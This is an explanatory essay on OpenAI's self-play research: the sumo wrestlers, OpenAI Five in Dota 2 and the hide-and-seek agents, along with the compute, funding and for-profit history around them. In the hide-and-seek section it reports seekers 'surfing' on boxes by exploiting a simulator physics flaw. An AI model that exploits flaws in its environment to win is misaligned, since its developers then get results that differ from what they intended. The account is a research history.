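# OpenAI's early self-play bet and its later turn to language model scaling

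## Why did OpenAI think self-play could lead to general AI?

OpenAI is the American company behind the GPT language models and ChatGPT. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded it in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. It aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual work a person can, and wanted that system to benefit everyone. Language models were a small part of its early work, much of which focused on agents that learn by acting in simulated worlds. In 2017 and 2018, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the research director, argued that agents competing with copies of themselves might keep improving until they reached AGI.

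OpenAI was small in July 2017, with 55 employees and 600 GPUs (the graphics chips used to train neural networks), according to an email from Sutskever that OpenAI (2024) published during its court fight with Musk. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's two AI laboratories, had around 100,000 GPUs.

### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error. An agent, say a simulated robot, observes its surroundings, acts, and now and then receives a number called a reward. The agent's policy is the function that turns observations into actions. In OpenAI's work that function is a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters so that actions that bring more reward than expected become more likely. Policy gradient methods do this with an estimate of the form

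$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$ is the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ gives to action $a_t$ after observation $o_t$. The advantage $A_t$ is how much better things went than expected. The update adjusts the parameters to make an action more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Sutskever described the same idea in his MIT lecture *OpenAI Meta-Learning and Self-Play*: "try some actions, and if you like them, increase the log probability" of those actions. OpenAI mostly used a version called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update changes the policy.

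Self-play means training an agent against current or earlier copies of itself. As the copies improve, the task gets harder without anyone redesigning it. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind, a rival laboratory, later gave the name autocurriculum to this sequence of ever harder tasks that competing agents create for one another (*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, 2019).

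Pretraining, which OpenAI eventually made its main method, starts from existing data. A model first learns from a large, general body of data, in GPT's case by predicting the next piece of text that people have written, and its developers then adapt it to particular tasks. A self-play system needs only a game and enough computing power to play it many times.

### The bet in OpenAI's own words

OpenAI explicitly linked self-play to AGI. On 8 June 2017, its blog post *Learning to cooperate, compete, and communicate*, about agents chasing each other around a simple 2D world, opened by calling competitive environments "stepping stones on the path to AGI". Four days later, Sutskever sent Musk the first of a planned series of fortnightly updates. Its five headings were compute, the video game Dota 2, rapid learning of new games, robotics, and "Self play as a key path to AGI".

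Under that last heading, Sutskever called self-play "magical". He wrote that a group of children will find each other's company challenging, and so will a group of superintelligences, provided they are about equally clever. The "solution" to self-play is therefore to become more and more intelligent, "without bound". Language models had no heading of their own, and if they were included at all, it was among "a few more cool smaller projects" at the end.

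In the email of 12 July 2017, Sutskever wrote that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment might use so much compute that there was a real chance of "waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm. Finding the algorithm would take "2–4 further years" of experiments "in a competitive multiagent simulation", which put the date at roughly 2023 to 2025. The email was also a request for money and hardware, and its other forecasts suggest that these dates should be discounted somewhat. Sutskever predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years and that there would be a complete solution to adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a neural network) by the end of August, but neither happened on schedule.

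OpenAI also endorsed self-play in public, not just in a pitch to a funder. Its October 2017 post *Competitive Self Play* expressed "increasing confidence that self-play will be a core part of powerful AI systems". The phrase "a key path" does not rule out other paths.

### The argument of the 2018 talks

Sutskever took the case on the road the next year. Online notes titled *Ilya Sutskever* date the MIT lecture to 1 February 2018. Hart (2018), in *Ilya Sutskever's Talk Transcript at ScaledML 2018*, records a shorter version for a machine learning conference. The abstract of a Toronto talk, Sutskever, in *Meta Learning and Self Play*, fits most of the case into one sentence: the difficulty rises in very small steps, the pressure to improve may never run out, and computing power takes the place of collected data. He never set the argument out formally, but it comes to something like this:

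1. In self-play the opponent is always about as strong as the agent, so the difficulty is always right.
2. Winning a game with simple rules can take very complex strategy, perhaps without limit.
3. Self-play turns compute into data.
4. Human brains grew large because human ancestors competed mainly with one another, so a society of competing agents might develop general intelligence in a similar way.

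Simple arithmetic supports the first premise. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, the result for an agent that wins with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$. This peaks at 0.25 when the players are equally matched ($p = 0.5$) and falls to about 0.01 when the agent wins 99 games in 100. In a policy gradient that subtracts the expected result, $p$, from each actual result, nearly every game in the lopsided match is a win with an advantage of 0.01, which hardly changes the policy. The one loss in a hundred carries most of the information. An agent that nearly always loses has the same problem with the signs reversed.

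Sutskever said at ScaledML that in self-play "You always win 50% of the time". Even matches make learning possible, but they don't determine what the agent learns. The outcome of an even match has a variance of 0.25, but so does a coin toss, and there is nothing to learn from that. Two copies of one policy split their games evenly whether the policy is brilliant, terrible or cycling through the same strategies.

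The best illustration of the second premise comes from Leibo and colleagues. They describe a solitaire game in which the player places black stones on a 19 by 19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. Once the player learns to line the edge, there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player who places white stones on alternate turns turns the game into Go.

The third premise was a bet on hardware. A system that learns from human examples depends on the number and quality of those examples, whereas in self-play, according to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), "the available data improves automatically as the agent gets better". Sutskever told the MIT audience that neural network processors were about to become much faster and that it would be important to have a use for the spare cycles. He repeated the hardware argument later in 2018 at NTECH, an internal conference of the chip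 maker NVIDIA. Martin's *Reinforcement Learning 'Really Works' for AI Against Pro Gamers, OpenAI Trailblazer Says* reports his figure of a 300,000-fold rise in compute over five years, from the image classifier AlexNet to the Go program AlphaGo Zero.

Sutskever based his fourth premise on human evolution rather than games. He said at MIT that once standing in the tribe mattered more for survival than "the tiger and the lion", a slightly larger brain really helped, because rivals had large brains too. He argued that self-play, if researchers followed it through, should produce a society of agents with language, negotiation, trade, politics and a justice system.

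He then offered a "speculative digression". If such a society is a plausible place for fully general intelligence to emerge, and if the rapid improvement of OpenAI's Dota bot carries over "once all the details are right", then the agents in the society should also become more competent very quickly. By his account, the bot had gone from random play to world champion level in about five months. This argument assumes that general intelligence could plausibly emerge in the society and concludes only that progress would be fast. The four premises have to make that assumption believable. At ScaledML he asked whether self-play could lead all the way to AGI, and answered that in the right set-up there is "basically no bound" to the complexity.

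### The precedents

Sutskever's oldest example was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from 1992. He told the MIT audience that it used Q-learning, a standard RL method, and beat the world champion. But Tesauro, who created the program, reports in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995) that it learned with TD(λ), which adjusts each prediction of the outcome towards the prediction one move later. He also reports that the strongest version lost a 40-game series by one point to Bill Robertie, a former world champion.

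TD-Gammon was still a remarkable result. A network with 40 hidden units, starting from random play and seeing only the raw board, reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games against itself. It reached master level only after Tesauro added features he had designed by hand for an earlier program. Experts changed their opening play because of TD-Gammon's moves, so Sutskever was right that it found new strategies. But Tesauro attributed some of this success to the dice, because random rolls forced the program into positions it would otherwise have missed. He warned that without dice, a program might settle on a "horrible strategy" that works only against itself. Researchers had already seen self-play go wrong in checkers and Go.

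The second precedent was Karl Sims's virtual creatures of 1994, which were built from blocks and fought over a cube while simulated evolution changed their shapes and behaviour. Sutskever presented them as a small-scale arms race. The lead did switch between species many times in some of Sims's runs, but in others one species stayed ahead and the race more or less stopped.

AlphaGo Zero was by far the strongest case for self-play. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the program the rules but no human games. It played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Its training showed none of the oscillation that earlier work had led people to expect.

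The program also used search, which OpenAI's agents lacked. Before each move in training, it ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, and the network learned to imitate the result. In a larger version, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search. A gap of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Looking ahead like this requires an exact model of the world, which Go players have but most other agents lack.

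### The sumo wrestlers

OpenAI ran its own test in 2017. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki, Sutskever and colleagues, 2017) introduced four two-player games in a physics simulator. In the sumo game, two humanoids with 17 powered joints each, or two four-legged "ants" with eight each, face each other in a round ring. An agent that knocks its opponent down or pushes it out gets +1,000, and the opponent gets −1,000. Both get −1,000 for a draw.

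A humanoid that moves its joints at random falls over and wins nothing, so there is no success for RL to reinforce. The researchers got round this by starting with a second reward at every time step:

$$r_t = \alpha_t s_t + (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathbb{I}[t=T]\,R$$

The step reward $s_t$ favours standing up and staying near the centre of the ring, $R$ is the result of the match, and the indicator $\mathbb{I}[t=T]$ makes it count only at the final step $T$. The weight $\alpha_t$ falls to zero over the first 500 training iterations. Sutskever told the MIT audience that the wrestlers "don't know anything about standing", but he left out this opening phase, when the researchers rewarded standing directly.

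The researchers did not reward charging, or sidestepping a charge at the edge of the ring, but the agents learned to do both. When the step reward stayed on throughout training, the agents learned only to stand and move towards the centre, and they lost to agents whose step reward had faded out. This is decent evidence that competition, rather than the hand-made reward, produced the interesting behaviour.

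The results gave less support to the idea that self-play automatically supplies the right opponent. When each agent trained against the newest version of its opponent, one could pull ahead early and the other never recovered. Training against randomly chosen past versions worked better. Bansal and colleagues trained sumo agents with different limits on how old an opponent could be, then played them against each other. Humanoids trained only against the latest version won 25% of their matches, while those trained against versions from the more recent half of training won 63%. Ants did best when their opponents came from the whole of training. Long training also produced agents that had adapted to one particular opponent and did badly against unfamiliar ones. For humanoids, training a pool of three policies together helped.

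The researchers then tested the humanoid's balance, and Sutskever showed this test in both talks. They removed the opponent and pushed the humanoid with bursts of simulated wind, which it had never encountered. For comparison, they did the same to a humanoid that had learned to walk without an opponent. The table shows the average number of time steps before the agent fell or left the arena, out of a maximum of 500.

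| Wind force | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo agent | 372 | 327 | 247 | 181 | 123 |
| Walking agent | 179 | 139 | 116 | 103 | 95 |

This is transfer, the use of what an agent learned in one task to do better in another, and the gap is large at the weaker forces. But OpenAI overstated the result in its blog post, writing that agents that had learned to walk "would fall over immediately". Under the weakest wind, those agents lasted 179 steps.

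The comparison is also loose, because the walker had trained for forward speed and had never been pushed. A humanoid that trained alone under random shoves would have been a better control, because it would have separated the effect of having an opponent from the effect of being pushed. Sutskever himself attributed the wrestler's balance to training against an opponent "that pushes it". The result therefore showed real but limited transfer, from keeping balance under one kind of pushing to keeping it under another.

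### What was evidence and what was conjecture

By early 2018, there was good evidence that self-play could turn compute into skill at a game that takes little compute to simulate, and that simple rules could lead to complex play. But skill can't grow "without bound" in a finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, because such a game has an optimal way to play. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses draw every time and have no reason to change anything. In Go, that limit was too far off to worry about, but a system that keeps improving at Go still learns only Go.

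OpenAI claimed in June 2017 that a multi-agent environment "has no stable equilibrium", so agents are always under pressure to get smarter. Leibo and colleagues, writing after the talks, expected self-play to approach an equilibrium in games with few strategies. They also described a worse outcome, in which agents in a game like rock-paper-scissors can keep changing strategies without improving, because each new strategy beats the last but loses to an earlier one. An agent that forgets how to beat its old opponents can fall into the same loop, which is one reason to keep those opponents in the training pool.

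The case for self-play depends heavily on Sutskever's proviso that the environment be set up right. For self-play to produce general intelligence, someone has to build a game that only a generally intelligent player can play well, and sumo wrestling isn't one. The proviso is the weakest part of the case because it shifts the hard problem from designing the agent to designing its environment.

The premise about brains was conjecture. Sutskever presented it as "my theory" and cited one paper on similarities between social apes and social birds. Leibo and colleagues trace a version of the idea to the 1970s. In that version, the need to manipulate others in the group drove the growth of intelligence until anatomy stopped it, but they treat this as one theory among others and also give cooperation a large role. Even if the theory is right about apes, nobody in 2018 had a simulated society in which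 intelligence grew in anything like this way. OpenAI's attempt to have agents develop a language was "still work in progress", according to the June 2017 email.

The evidence for the condition about speed came from one bot in one game. OpenAI attributed the bot's improvement to new features and better algorithms as well as to scale, so some of the speed came from the engineers' work.

Writers outside OpenAI were less optimistic. In the same month as the MIT lecture, Irpan (2018) published *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, and Quanta Magazine (2018) reported that researchers were struggling to apply self-play systems beyond games.

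### Useful tasks, and a remark about language

Sutskever said at MIT that the "biggest open question" was how to train agents in self-play so that they can then "solve a battery of tasks that is useful for us", tasks that people specify from outside. Agents in self-play learn whatever skills help them win, and he admitted that it is hard to control which skills those are. Half a year earlier, in his July email, he had listed a closely related problem, using an understanding of "thing A" to learn "thing B", among the key ideas still missing.

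He had hoped to let simulated robots learn physical skills through self-play and then fine-tune them on a useful task that researchers could not otherwise solve. At ScaledML he acknowledged that this "hasn't been done". OpenAI later tried something similar with its hide-and-seek agents, with mixed results.

When someone at MIT asked whether agents would need an accurate simulation of the physical world, Sutskever compared self-play to school. An agent would learn to solve problems, negotiate and persist, then enter the real world, find that many of its assumptions were false, and keep training. The comparison is reasonable, but it assumes that an agent can use the general lessons outside the game where it learned them, which was the open question.

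Another questioner called the state of generative language modelling "pretty abysmal" and asked what would improve it. Sutskever agreed that language was "still far from great", but said that training bigger, deeper language models would "go surprisingly far", even without any particular innovation. He said a model with a thousand layers would probably be "pretty amazing", and that the computing power for it would arrive soon. He also thought something basic was missing, because researchers train a model and then freeze it, even though the training is "where the magic really happens". OpenAI had not yet published its first GPT model. The questioner had described language as a sub-problem on the way to AGI, and Sutskever answered the question as posed, without offering bigger language models as an alternative to the society of agents.

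## What did the Dota 2 bots show?

Dota 2, which Valve released in 2013, is a game for two teams of five. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. Heroes collect gold, buy items and grow stronger during the game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) gives a typical game length of 45 minutes, or about 20,000 decisions per hero, compared with 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. Players see only the parts of the map near their own team, so they have to guess what the other team is doing.

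OpenAI chose the full five-a-side game because it looked too hard for existing methods. OpenAI (2019) recalled after the project's biggest win that its researchers had expected to need new ideas such as hierarchical RL, in which a high-level policy sets goals for a lower-level one. When OpenAI (2018) introduced its five-hero team, it also hoped that systems able to solve complex video games would be "highly general, with applications outside of games".

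### One hero, then five

The first bot played a much simpler version of the game, with one hero against one. In March 2017 it could beat other bots, but human opponents confused it. OpenAI started randomising the heroes' health, speed and starting level during training, and the bot began to beat people as well. By 12 July it had beaten the team's best test player, who ranked in the top 30 in North America at one-against-one. But Sutskever told Musk in an email that day that people could still exploit it "by playing weirdly". Human players had found weaknesses that the bot's own copies never exploited. When one test player kept winning, OpenAI increased the randomisation until that player started to lose.

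On 11 August 2017 the bot went undefeated against several professionals at The International, the game's world championship. In *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, Irpan called this awesome but doubted that a breakthrough was behind it. He guessed that the bot could play only one hero and that OpenAI had put a lot of "grunt work" into an off-the-shelf algorithm, probably PPO. OpenAI's later accounts largely support his view. OpenAI also conceded that its team knew that clever strategies could beat the bot.

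The five-hero version, OpenAI Five, was beating amateur teams by June 2018. The table shows its main matches from then on, as Berner and colleagues list them.

| Date | Opponent | Won–lost | Length of games (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Team of commentators | 2–1 | wins 22, 25; loss 36 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 | win 17; losses 49, 39 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | Pain Gaming and "Chinese Legends", at The International | 0–2 | losses 52, 46 |
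| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 | wins 49, 48, 32 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 | wins 24 to 28 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 | wins 17 to 32 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the reigning world champions | 2–0 | wins 38, 21 |

In August 2018, all of OpenAI Five's wins were quick. It focused on big group fights early in the game and could not recover if they went badly. The audience had picked the heroes for one of its August losses, so that game is weaker evidence about its play. Later versions gathered resources when they were behind, and two of the wins over Team Lithium took more than 48 minutes.

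### How OpenAI Five learned

Seven or eight times a second, each hero's network received about 16,000 numbers describing the game, such as positions, health and the time left before a spell could be used again. The network had 159 million parameters, most of them in a recurrent layer, which carried information forward from one moment to the next because enemies kept disappearing from view. Five identical copies of the network controlled the five heroes, and an extra input identified the hero each copy controlled. Each copy produced an action, a target for the action, and an estimate of future reward that was used in training to calculate the advantage.

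Tens of thousands of processor cores ran the games and sent off the results after every 34 seconds of play. Up to 1,536 GPUs then used PPO to update the policy. PPO maximises

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\right)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid o_t)}$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ compares the probability of an action under the new policy with its probability under the policy that actually played. The clip function holds that ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and OpenAI set $\epsilon$ to 0.2. Suppose the old policy chose some attack 10% of the time and it went better than expected. The objective rewards raising that probability to 12% but no further, so one lucky fight can't overturn the whole policy. If the attack went badly, the reward for making it rarer stops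 at 8%. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, the full penalty still applies if the update makes a bad action more likely.

After every 32 updates, the machines running the games fetched the new parameters, often in the middle of a game. This had to happen fast because, in small-scale tests, learning slowed significantly when the training data was only about eight versions old, a delay of a few minutes.

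OpenAI Five played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. The older opponents were there to stop it from going round in circles, as agents can in a game like rock-paper-scissors. Each stored version $i$ had a score $q_i$, and the system picked it with a probability $p_i$ proportional to $e^{q_i}$. Whenever the current agent beat that version, its score fell:

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{0.01}{N p_i}$$

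Here $N$ is the number of stored versions. An old version's score didn't change when it beat the current agent. Dividing by $p_i$ cancels out how often a version is picked, so on average its score falls at a rate that depends only on how often the current agent beats it. The agent stopped facing opponents it could reliably beat and more often faced those whose tricks still worked. For example, an agent that moved on to scissors and forgot how to handle rock would soon face rock again and lose.

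This protects an agent only against strategies that some earlier version has played. It does not help against the sort of odd human play that beat the one-against-one bot if no earlier version ever tried it.

### Ten months of training, and then two

The training run that beat OG started on 30 June 2018. Over the next ten months Valve kept changing the game and OpenAI kept adding features, and retraining from scratch after each change would have cost far too much. The team instead changed the network's structure while keeping its behaviour the same, a method it called surgery. To add a new input, for example, the engineers extended a weight matrix $W$ to $[\,W \;\; 0\,]$. Because of the zeros, the new input has no effect at first, and training then adjusts them if the input is useful. OpenAI did more than twenty surgeries, and it moved the agent to a new version of Dota eight days before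 the OG match.

By that match, the run had used 770±50 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. The figure counts only the GPUs that calculated the updates, which made up roughly 30% of the cost. Most of the rest was spent on running the games and choosing the heroes' moves. OpenAI estimated that the bots had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota.

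In May 2019 the team started training again from random parameters, using the final design throughout. This run, called Rerun, took two months and 150±5 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of the original compute, and it won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. It was still improving when OpenAI stopped it. But Rerun used a design that OpenAI had worked out during the first run, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI could have beaten OG with a fifth of the compute.

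### Was it really that good?

OpenAI Five's two games against OG were strong evidence of its skill, but too few to show that it had no weakness opponents could exploit. OpenAI therefore let the public play against it online from 18 to 21 April 2019, in an event called Arena. OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4%. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning a total of 42 games.

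Human teams abandoned 3,140 of the 7,215 games that OpenAI counted as wins. People often quit when they were losing, or before the game began if they disliked the choice of heroes. Without those games, the record is 4,075 wins and 42 losses, or 99.0%. Arena was a much better test than the OG match of whether ordinary players could find a trick that worked every time, and mostly they couldn't. But they had only four days to look for one, and probably few of the teams were close to OG's level.

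### What people supplied

OpenAI Five learned almost entirely without records of human games, although human knowledge influenced it in other ways. The team used such records only when randomising the items heroes bought in training, to choose substitutes that people usually buy.

The first was the reward. Winning was worth 5 points, but OpenAI also gave 6 for destroying an enemy barracks, 2.25 for an outer tower, and small amounts for gold and experience, and took away 1 when a hero died. Team members who knew the game had set these values at the start. Berner and colleagues ran a small experiment that rewarded only winning and losing. The agents reached 155 on TrueSkill, a rating system that estimates skill from wins and losses, while a simple bot hand-scripted by OpenAI scored about 105. In an earlier test, the one-against-one bot learned about ten times more slowly without the extra rewards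 and reached only semi-professional level. Agents could therefore learn to play decently without the extra rewards, but neither experiment got close to champion level.

Scripts chose which items to buy and which abilities to improve, and they controlled the courier that delivers the items. Shopping is part of Dota strategy, so the scripts gave the agent a fair amount of help. OpenAI thought the agent could eventually do better without them, but it had seen agents try a new action, do badly with it and never use it again.

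The same problem came up with Roshan, a powerful monster that sits in one place on the map. Early in training the heroes couldn't beat it, and they learned to avoid it permanently. The engineers fixed this by randomising Roshan's health, so that it was sometimes easy to kill. This counts against Sutskever's claim that self-play always sets the right level of difficulty. Self-play did this for the opposing team, but people had to adjust the difficulty of the rest of the game by hand.

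OpenAI Five could also play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. Before the OG match, OpenAI spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes, but the bots reached only about the 95th percentile of players with the new ones, well short of professional level. In early training, a pool of 80 heroes slowed learning by only about 20%, which suggests that the restriction was mostly a convenience. I give the 25-hero result more weight because it comes from the stage of training that matters for beating champions.

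The small pool also helped with choosing heroes. Seventeen heroes make 4,900,896 possible pairings of two teams, few enough for OpenAI to calculate the agent's estimated chance of winning each one in advance and choose accordingly. All 117 heroes would make about 22 quadrillion. In the first game against OG, the agent's estimate of its chance of winning rose from 53% to 65% after the humans' first pick.

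Finally, OpenAI Five read the state of the game directly as numbers, while a human player has to look around the map and click on things to get the same information. OpenAI wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and processing screen images would have multiplied the computation needed. But reading the state directly removed one of the ways in which a video game is supposed to resemble the messy real world. The bots' average reaction time of 217 milliseconds was only a little faster than a typical person's 250, so reflexes probably don't explain the win.

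### How fast did the bots improve?

The one-against-one bot's rapid progress was the basis for Sutskever's forecast that a society of agents might improve very quickly. The five-hero version, OpenAI Five, made a similar impression inside OpenAI. On 23 April 2018 Shivon Zilis, who worked with OpenAI and kept Musk informed, told him Altman had said that the "sharp rise in Dota bot performance" was making people there worry that AGI would come sooner than they had thought, according to an email quoted in PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2*. That day's version of OpenAI Five was the first to beat the team's scripted bot, which Berner and colleagues describe as good enough to beat beginners but not amateurs.

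Part of the steep rise comes from the rating scale. Random play scores 0 on OpenAI's TrueSkill scale, and the version that beat OG scores 254. A gap of 8.3 points means the stronger agent wins about 80% of the time. TrueSkill assumes performance follows a bell curve, where an 80% win rate corresponds to a gap of 0.84 standard deviations. Doubling the gap to 16.6 points gives 1.68 standard deviations, or a win rate of about 95%. Tripling it gives more than 99%.

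An agent can therefore gain hundreds of points by beating a long series of opponents, each a little better than the last. The first 105 points cover about a dozen steps of 8.3 points, and an agent that has gained them still can't beat an amateur. Berner and colleagues suggest that the curve rose so quickly to 200 early on because it is easier to learn to beat bad players consistently. They also tested old versions of the agent on the final version of the game, which those agents had never trained on. This made the later progress look somewhat bigger than it was.

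Rerun's progress is easier to interpret because its hardware stayed the same. It gained 210 points in its first 13 days, 22 in the next seven, and 26 in the 22 days after that. Its average daily gain was therefore about fourteen times smaller in the last period than in the first. Rerun was still improving, though, since a gap of 26 points means winning more than 99% of games against the version from day 20.

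OpenAI attributed much of the improvement between the defeats of August 2018 and the win over OG to eight times as much training compute. It reported that the later version won 99.9% of its games against the August one, again on a game version that favoured the newer agent. Using more machines at once also saved time. In early training, a batch eight times as large reached the same skill in about 2.5 times fewer updates, but used roughly three times as much compute in total.

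Better design also improved the results. Rerun outperformed the original using 150 petaflop/s-days of compute instead of 770, because the engineers knew more about how to set up the training. Competition between the agents drove the learning in both runs, so it can't explain the difference. The pace of the Dota project is therefore a poor guide to how fast a society of agents would improve if left to itself.

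### More scale, and more money

OpenAI concluded that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale". PPO, a fairly ordinary algorithm, could learn to plan over 6 to 12 minutes of play without the hierarchical methods that researchers had expected to need. Szymon Sidor, who helped set the project's research direction, said in Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* that most of the work was engineering to make existing algorithms run at a larger scale.

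The method needed enormous amounts of fresh experience. Using each piece of data even two or three times could halve the speed of learning. Berner and colleagues therefore limited their prediction to zero-sum games between two teams that a computer can run in hundreds of thousands of copies at once. OpenAI reused its training software, Rapid, to teach a robot hand to turn a block, but the hand learned that skill from scratch. The Dota agents' skills transferred only to a closely related task. They could play alongside human teammates without having trained for it, which surprised OpenAI.

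OpenAI knew it needed more hardware even before the bots' first public win. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that each Dota experiment was using more than 1,000 processor cores for the one-against-one game alone, and that experiments on the full game would have to be at least ten times larger. He wanted ten times as many GPUs within a month or two. Musk replied the next morning that they should find the cheapest way to make sure compute was "not a constraint". In July Sutskever asked for 5,000 GPUs, which would cost $12 million plus $5–6 million a year to run, and estimated that AGI would take less than $10 billion in hardware. Musk's lawyers later said in a court filing quoted by PC Gamer that Musk personally phoned Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, to get more discounted compute for Dota.

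On the evening of the win at The International, Musk wrote to OpenAI's leaders: "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event." Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified about this in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit over the company's move away from its nonprofit structure. The News International's *Musk vs OpenAI* reports his account that Musk had earlier said a major public achievement would mean it was time to create a for-profit company. Miller (2026) reports that Brockman also testified that Musk supported the change, especially after the Dota win. Brockman was defending OpenAI against Musk, so he had a clear interest in giving this account. The jury sided with OpenAI. According to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk knew about the for-profit plan and supported it, and that he sued too late.

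The messages OpenAI published support Brockman's account of the timing, but also show that the idea predated the win. On 13 July 2017, a month before The International, Brockman told Zilis that he and Sutskever agreed with Musk that a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure. Eight days later, Brockman proposed to Musk that OpenAI become a for-profit AI research and hardware company starting in 2018.

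## What did the hide-and-seek agents learn, and did it transfer?

OpenAI Five learned from a detailed reward in a game that Valve had spent years designing. For its next big test of self-play, OpenAI built a much simpler game with a much simpler reward. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated arena with one to three hiders, one to three seekers, randomly placed walls, three to nine boxes and two ramps. The agents can move, grab and drag objects, or lock them in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

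Each game lasts 240 time steps. The seekers can't move for the first 40%, which gives the hiders time to prepare, and nobody earns any reward during this time. At every step after that, the hiders get +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. Agents also lose reward if they stray too far outside the arena, but they get nothing for touching a box or a ramp.

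OpenAI trained the agents with PPO, using the same training system as for Dota. The default network had 1.6 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as OpenAI Five's. Each agent acted on its own observations and memory.

### Six strategies

At first the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build a fort by dragging boxes together or against walls and locking them, so the seekers couldn't see in or take it apart. About 75 million episodes later, the seekers learned to push a ramp up to the fort and climb in.

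After only another 10 million episodes, the hiders learned to respond by dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena during the preparation phase and locking them there before building the fort. Baker and colleagues thought this fourth stage would be the last.

After 380 million episodes in total, the seekers learned to "surf". A seeker brought a box to one of the locked ramps, climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box and rode it to the fort. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so a seeker could grab the box under its feet and take it along. The hiders then learned to lock every box before the seekers could move.

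This is a good example of an autocurriculum. Seekers had little reason to move ramps until the hiders shut themselves in, and hiders had no reason to lock ramps away until the seekers used them. OpenAI said it hadn't known that its environment supported some of the strategies.

The default model took 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion time steps, and 34 hours to reach ramp defence. At that speed, 380 million episodes would take about four days. Larger batches, which use more experience per update, cut the time drastically, but batch sizes of 32,000 and above all needed about the same number of episodes. Models trained with the two smallest batch sizes, 8,000 and 16,000, never reached ramp defence in the episodes OpenAI allowed. They might have reached it with more training, but scale clearly mattered here, as it had in Dota.

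When Baker and colleagues randomised the arena less, fewer of the six stages appeared. In some of the simpler versions, the hiders ended up running away with a box as a shield.

### Competition compared with novelty

Researchers already had another way to make agents explore without setting them tasks. Intrinsic motivation rewards an agent for finding something new. OpenAI compared hide-and-seek with a form of intrinsic motivation that counts how often the agent has visited each state and gives larger rewards for states it has rarely visited. A typical bonus is $1/\sqrt{N}$ for a state visited $N$ times, so the bonus is 1 for the first visit and 0.1 for the hundredth.

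The result depends heavily on what counts as a state. When OpenAI counted only the positions of the boxes, the agents moved boxes around, because that was the only way to earn the bonus. When it counted everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe, they interacted with the boxes much less. Each added number multiplies the possible states. Two numbers divided into ten ranges each give 100 states, while ten such numbers give 10 billion. With that many states, almost everything an agent does is new, so it has no particular reason to pick up a box.

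OpenAI concluded that competition would be a more scalable way to learn "human-relevant skills". The comparison supports competition over this kind of novelty bonus, but the hide-and-seek agents had both opponents and a goal that made boxes useful, so it doesn't separate the effects of the two. Training only the hider, against a simple scripted seeker, would have kept the goal without the arms race and shown how much the arms race added.

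### The transfer tests

The videos of forts and surfing show only that the agents became good at hide-and-seek, so OpenAI tested whether they could apply what they had learned to five new single-agent tasks.

"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" compared three starting points for training on new tasks: a network trained on hide-and-seek, one trained with the novelty bonus, and one with random parameters. Sutskever had called transfer the biggest open question in 2018. This was a fairly easy form of the problem, since the new tasks used controls, observations and objects similar to those in hide-and-seek.

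| Task | What the agent has to do | Effect of training on hide-and-seek first |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch objects move out of sight and predict how many went left or right | Slightly worse than the novelty bonus |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the starting point | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover, using ramps to get between rooms | Slightly better than both |
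| Construction from blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter of boxes around a cylinder | Same final score, slightly slower learning |

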